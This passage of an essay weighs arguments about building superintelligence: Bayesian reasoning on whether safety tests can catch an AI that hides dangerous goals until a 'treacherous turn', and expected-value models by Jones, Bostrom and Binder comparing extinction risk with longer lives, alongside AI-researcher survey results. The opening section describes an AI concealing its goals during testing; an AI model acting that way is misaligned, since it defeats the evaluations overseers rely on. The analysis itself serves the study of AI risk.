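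But Danaher is right that good behavior has to count for something, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system has dangerous goals. If it does, there is a 20% chance that it will give itself away during testing. A safe system never behaves in a way that looks dangerous. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the system is dangerous is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

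If they find something, the probability is 100%. The 30% we started with is the average of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is. So anyone who would become more worried after a bad result has to become at least slightly less worried after a good one. Pessimists who cite the attacks of 2026 as evidence must also be somewhat reassured by models that had a similar opportunity and stopped.

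Passing the first set of tests is only weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous system would usually pass too. If the tests instead caught 90% of dangerous systems, a clean result would lower the chance that the system is dangerous from 30% to about 4%. Running the first set a thousand times might not help, because a system that hides its goals once will probably do so again. Stronger evidence could come from a test that a dangerous system would probably fail, such as one in which different motives lead to different actions. Developers could also test a system early, since Bostrom himself allows that there may be a brief moment before it realizes that it should hide anything.

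Danaher adds that the treacherous turn would cast doubt on benefits too, because an AI might help us as part of a plan to turn on us later. This seems manageable for medicine, since a controlled trial can show whether a drug works even if we don't know why its designer made it. We have no equally good way to test the designer's motives.

### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

Optimists also avoid evidence when they conclude that everything will be fine because nobody can predict what will happen. Alexander named this the safe uncertainty fallacy in his reply to Cowen. He says people had long reasoned the same way about when powerful AI would arrive. Because nobody could say when, they assumed it wouldn't be soon, and then progress went faster than most of them expected.

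Cowen has a better argument than the one Alexander makes fun of. He thinks it is easier to describe how a civilization could be destroyed than how a good future would fit together, so people tend to become gloomier the longer they discuss the subject. Nobody in the fifteenth century could have explained how the printing press would work out well. This is a good reason not to think frightening stories are more likely just because they seem more detailed. But it only rebuts a bad argument for doom and doesn't weaken Carlsmith's premises.

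The reverse inference is also a fallacy. Someone might conclude that a treacherous turn will happen because nobody can rule it out, which is the habit Danaher objects to. People can also predict a particular benefit this way. When Hassabis suggested that disease might end within the next decade or so, he added, "I don't see why not." That would be a good reason if he had looked for obstacles and found none, but Ricks and Kirchuk, who both run drug companies, named some.

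## Do the possible gains balance the possible losses?

Even if benefit and catastrophe were equally likely, they would balance only if the gain mattered exactly as much as the loss. Most people who deny that the two matter equally point out that extinction is permanent. If developers wait twenty years to build a superintelligence that cures cancer, the cure arrives twenty years late, but if they build one too early and it kills everyone, no one is left to try again.

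Part of the promised gain is wealth, and extra wealth matters less the more people already have. Another $10,000 a year would transform the life of a family living on $5,000, but a millionaire might not notice it. A catastrophe that killed everyone would take away all of their wealth, including the part that matters most to them.

But for many people the loss from a delay is permanent too. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and a cure that arrives in 2050 can't help someone who died of the disease in 2049. Piper took this objection seriously even though she wanted to slow AI down. Anyone who counts irreversible losses has to count these deaths and ask how they compare with the loss of everyone alive and everyone who would have come later.

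### When even odds do cancel

Some invented numbers show what the comparison depends on. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average. A superintelligence built today would either give everyone 80 more years or kill everyone at once, and if nobody builds it today, nobody ever will. If *q* is the chance of catastrophe, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *q*) × 80 > 40

In this case, success adds 40 years to each life and catastrophe takes 40 away, so the expected gains and losses balance when the risk of catastrophe is 50%.

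Counting future generations does not necessarily tip the balance against building, even though extinction would prevent all their lives. If a superintelligence would also lengthen those lives from 80 years to 160, each future person gains 80 years from success and loses 80 from catastrophe, so the break-even risk is still 50%.

The answer changes if longer lives would come anyway. Suppose ordinary medicine, or a superintelligence built more carefully, would deliver the same treatments in fifty years. Suppose also that 100 million people are born each year for the next thousand years, which makes 100 billion people. They live 160 years in either case, because even those born tomorrow would be only 50 when the treatments arrived. Hurrying helps only the 8 billion people alive now. To favor hurrying, assume that all of them would otherwise miss the treatments. In billions of life-years, the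 total without hurrying is

8 × 40 + 100 × 160 = 16,320

and the total if people hurry and succeed is

8 × 80 + 100 × 160 = 16,640

The break-even risk therefore falls from 50% to about 1.9% (1 − 16,320/16,640), because most of the people whose lives are at risk have nothing to gain from haste.

Delay can also lower the risk. Go back to counting only people alive now, and suppose that a fifth of them would die during a ten-year wait, after five years on average. If the risk at the end of the wait is *q*′, average life expectancy is

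0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × [10 + 80 × (1 − *q*′)]

With a 20% risk today, building immediately gives people 64 years on average. Waiting gives them 66.6 years if the risk falls to 10%, but only 63.4 if it falls to 15%. With a 5% risk today, building immediately gives them 76 years, and waiting gives them 73 even if the delay eliminates the risk.

Someone who counts only the living can therefore have good reason not to wait for perfect safety. In the last case, the people alive now lose three years each to the delay, or 24 billion life-years in total. But removing a 5% risk of extinction is worth 800 billion life-years to the 100 billion people still to come.

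### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, made a more careful version of this comparison, which the *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. He starts with wealth. Let *c* be a person's yearly consumption, as a multiple of the present American average. The person's utility for the year is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or *ū* + log *c* if γ = 1

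Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant *ū* makes being alive better than being dead. Gamma (γ) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

To set *ū*, Jones uses how much money Americans will give up to reduce their risk of dying. This implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. If γ = 2, *ū* is 7, so utility is 7 − 1/*c*. A person with average consumption has a utility of 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. If γ = 1, utility is 6 + log *c*, which rises slowly but has no upper limit.

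In his first model, running an advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. People should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because at that point the expected loss from another 1% risk equals the gain from another 10% of growth. If γ = 1, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If γ = 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start for either value of γ.

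Jones made up the yearly risks, and doubling the risk changes the best choice from running the AI for 40 years to never turning it on. The first model is therefore more useful for seeing what the decision depends on than for deciding what to do.

### Why longer lives raise the acceptable risk

His second model avoids having to guess the yearly risk. It treats extinction as a one-time gamble and asks what chance of it people should accept. If *U*₀ is total welfare without the AI and *U*ₐ is total welfare if the AI works, the highest acceptable risk is

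1 − *U*₀/*U*ₐ

Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half. The table gives the highest risk Jones finds acceptable in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
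|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For γ = 2, going from fast growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 points. Infinite wealth can add at most 1 to a yearly utility of 6, but an extra year of life adds at least another 6. Jones says lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", since one adds years of life and the other takes them away.

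If he is right, the promise of cures is a much stronger reason to build a superintelligence than the promise of riches. For someone who doubts that the cures would arrive, the relevant columns are the ones without them, where the acceptable risk is under 8% unless γ is close to 1.

In this model, giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether the AI reduces death rates. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates don't change. If the AI halves death rates, the added weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer. In a simpler example from Jones, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a 50% risk, as in the second case above.

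These high figures assume that the death rate without AI stays at 1% forever, so people who decline the gamble never get longer lives by any other route. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extends Jones's model to include pauses, and a 2025 correction to the code showed that a pause is worthwhile under some assumptions.

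Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each gives an individual a 10% chance of dying. He notes that many people don't consider the two equivalent, and that their view could justify more caution. Their view is understandable, since if a tenth of the population died, the other nine tenths could rebuild.

### Bostrom's surgery

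Bostrom's 2026 paper, which compares humanity to a heart patient considering an operation, counts only people now alive. Its simplest calculation has the same form as the first case above but a far larger prize. People have 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, which is how long they would live on average if they kept the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties. Since

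(1 − *q*) × 1,400 > 40

for any *q* below about 97%, building the machine raises life expectancy even if it will very probably kill everyone. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the same formula would give a break-even risk of 33%.

Bostrom then lets people choose when to build it. Let *q*₀ be the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

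*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*q*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no time at all if this is negative. Suppose the risk today is 50%. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years. If research removes 90% a year, the wait is under two years, because the risk soon becomes tiny. If it removes only 1% a year, people should launch immediately, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the slow gain in safety.

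Under the formula, if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people launch once it has fallen to about 19%, however high it was at first. At that level, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during the year, and most of them would have survived the launch. People who care less about the distant future wait longer. If they discount it by 3% a year, they launch when the risk is about 15%.

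In more elaborate versions, the recommended timing changes but seldom involves decades of delay. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system rather than weaker ones. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years before full use.

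He also finds that people's interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less time to wait and the poor have less to lose. Jones similarly expects poor people to accept larger gambles, because extra consumption would benefit them more.

### What the living would choose

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be more impatient for AI than most people. His opposition doesn't refute that reasoning, which concerns narrow self-interest, but people want more than long lives for themselves.

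In an online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reader accepted that the arithmetic was correct but thought it assumed away almost every moral and practical problem, and expected others to quote it as support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the paper's perspective is the right one overall, but considers it one part of a more complicated view and worth studying separately for that reason.

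The arithmetic has an odd implication even for people who care only about those now alive. Bostrom notes that *q* could stand for the expected share of the population that dies, not only for the chance that everyone does. Imagine a machine certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. The average is

0.04 × 1,400 = 56 years

which is more than 40, so the simplest model favors using it. Hardly anyone would agree. A sum of life-years can tell us whether the average goes up, but it doesn't show that the people who die have been treated acceptably.

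Bostrom partly addresses this by giving extra years less value when someone already has many. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Valuing extra years this way makes his models more cautious but doesn't change their general pattern.

Bostrom left out future generations to keep the paper short. In a preface to the online version, he writes that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk, and that it may never appear. The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) suggests how that analysis might differ. Binder weighs the danger of AI against the chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait. His model doesn't count individual deaths, because humanity can survive them.

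Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and AI safety again improves by 10% a year. To maximize humanity's chance of survival, people should wait until the risk from AI is about 1%, not 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years instead of nine. If the other dangers carry a 0.5% chance each year, the acceptable risk is about 4.5%.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worries that selfish people who want to survive would accept a higher risk, so giving them better safety techniques might only encourage them to launch sooner. Given the gap between 1% and 19%, a company's leaders could sincerely want to live and still take a risk many times too large for future generations.

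### Now, later or never

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that people have to choose between gambling on a superintelligence now and never having one. They would consider it a great tragedy if nobody ever created smarter-than-human minds, and they want people to take the time to do it properly. One objection is that people will die because of the delay. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence built in a hurry would kill those same people.

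Besides ordinary medical research and narrow AI, they recommend preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If this worked, the losses from delay would be less permanent. But nobody has revived a preserved human brain, and even if everyone signed up, a 10% chance of success would reduce the expected loss by only a tenth.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. He uses it to show that old people value staying alive. It also suggests that many would be reluctant to risk the time they have, even for something much better.

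The false-choice objection is fair against the 97% figure, which compares building the machine now with never building it. It doesn't apply to Bostrom's later models, which are about how long to wait. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "madness" to gamble on superintelligence while accepting that it would probably kill everyone. Under Bostrom's formula, that gamble would also not be worth taking today if safety improved by 10% a year. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast safety research can reduce the risk, and whether a pause would allow time for it.

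Bostrom worries that during a pause, development might continue in secret or move to less careful countries, and that governments might exempt their armed forces. He also thinks a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because each time the launch date came, people might prefer to wait a little longer. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off.

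These dangers are real, but they don't make a pause as irreversible as a launch that causes extinction, because people can still end a ban that has lasted too long. The comparison is closer for someone who is 80, because a ban that ends in thirty years is effectively permanent for them.

Other medical progress would make waiting easier to justify. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90%. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer superintelligence, because fewer people would die in that time than now die in ten years. His model therefore gives some support to the medical research that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, although he is much less willing than they are to wait without it.

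### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers, also bears on whether people should treat the odds as even. Katja Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023, asking them to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the responses of the 2,704 who answered this question.

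| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, with people flourishing far more than before | 23% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, for instance extinction | 9% | 5% |

About 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among all respondents, 38% gave it at least a 10% chance. According to Grace and colleagues, the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2023, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%.

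On average, the researchers thought an extremely good outcome was about two and a half times as likely as an extremely bad one. If we take these averages as *p* and *q*, the expected gain equals the expected loss when the bad outcome is about two and a half times as bad as the good one is good. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as rapid flourishing is good would still expect a net loss from these two outcomes.

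The numbers are not very reliable, however. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, though Grace and colleagues found no sign that this greatly distorted the results. The wording of the questions seems to matter more. When the survey asked directly about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the mean answer was 16%, but the mean for all extremely bad outcomes was only 9%. An outcome can't be more likely than a broader category that includes it, so these answers are inconsistent unless some researchers counted a permanent loss of power as merely "on balance bad".

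Other groups give very different answers. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that three quarters of the participants in a newer forecasting exercise gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. These participants had chosen to take part, and many held views common among people who work on AI safety.

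The researchers were also divided about the speed of AI progress. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 38% chose faster progress and 27% chose the current speed. These answers date from 2023. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the answers of 241 language models with the researchers' answers. The models were trained on human writing, so their agreement that the risk is substantial adds little independent evidence.

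The researchers' direct estimates of the risk average 16%, which is far above the 4.9% Jones accepts for faster growth alone when γ = 2, but well below the 29% he accepts if AI also halves the death rate. Someone who accepted both sets of numbers would therefore build a superintelligence only if they expected it to reduce deaths as well as speed up growth. The 29% is too high, though, if death rates would eventually fall without AI.
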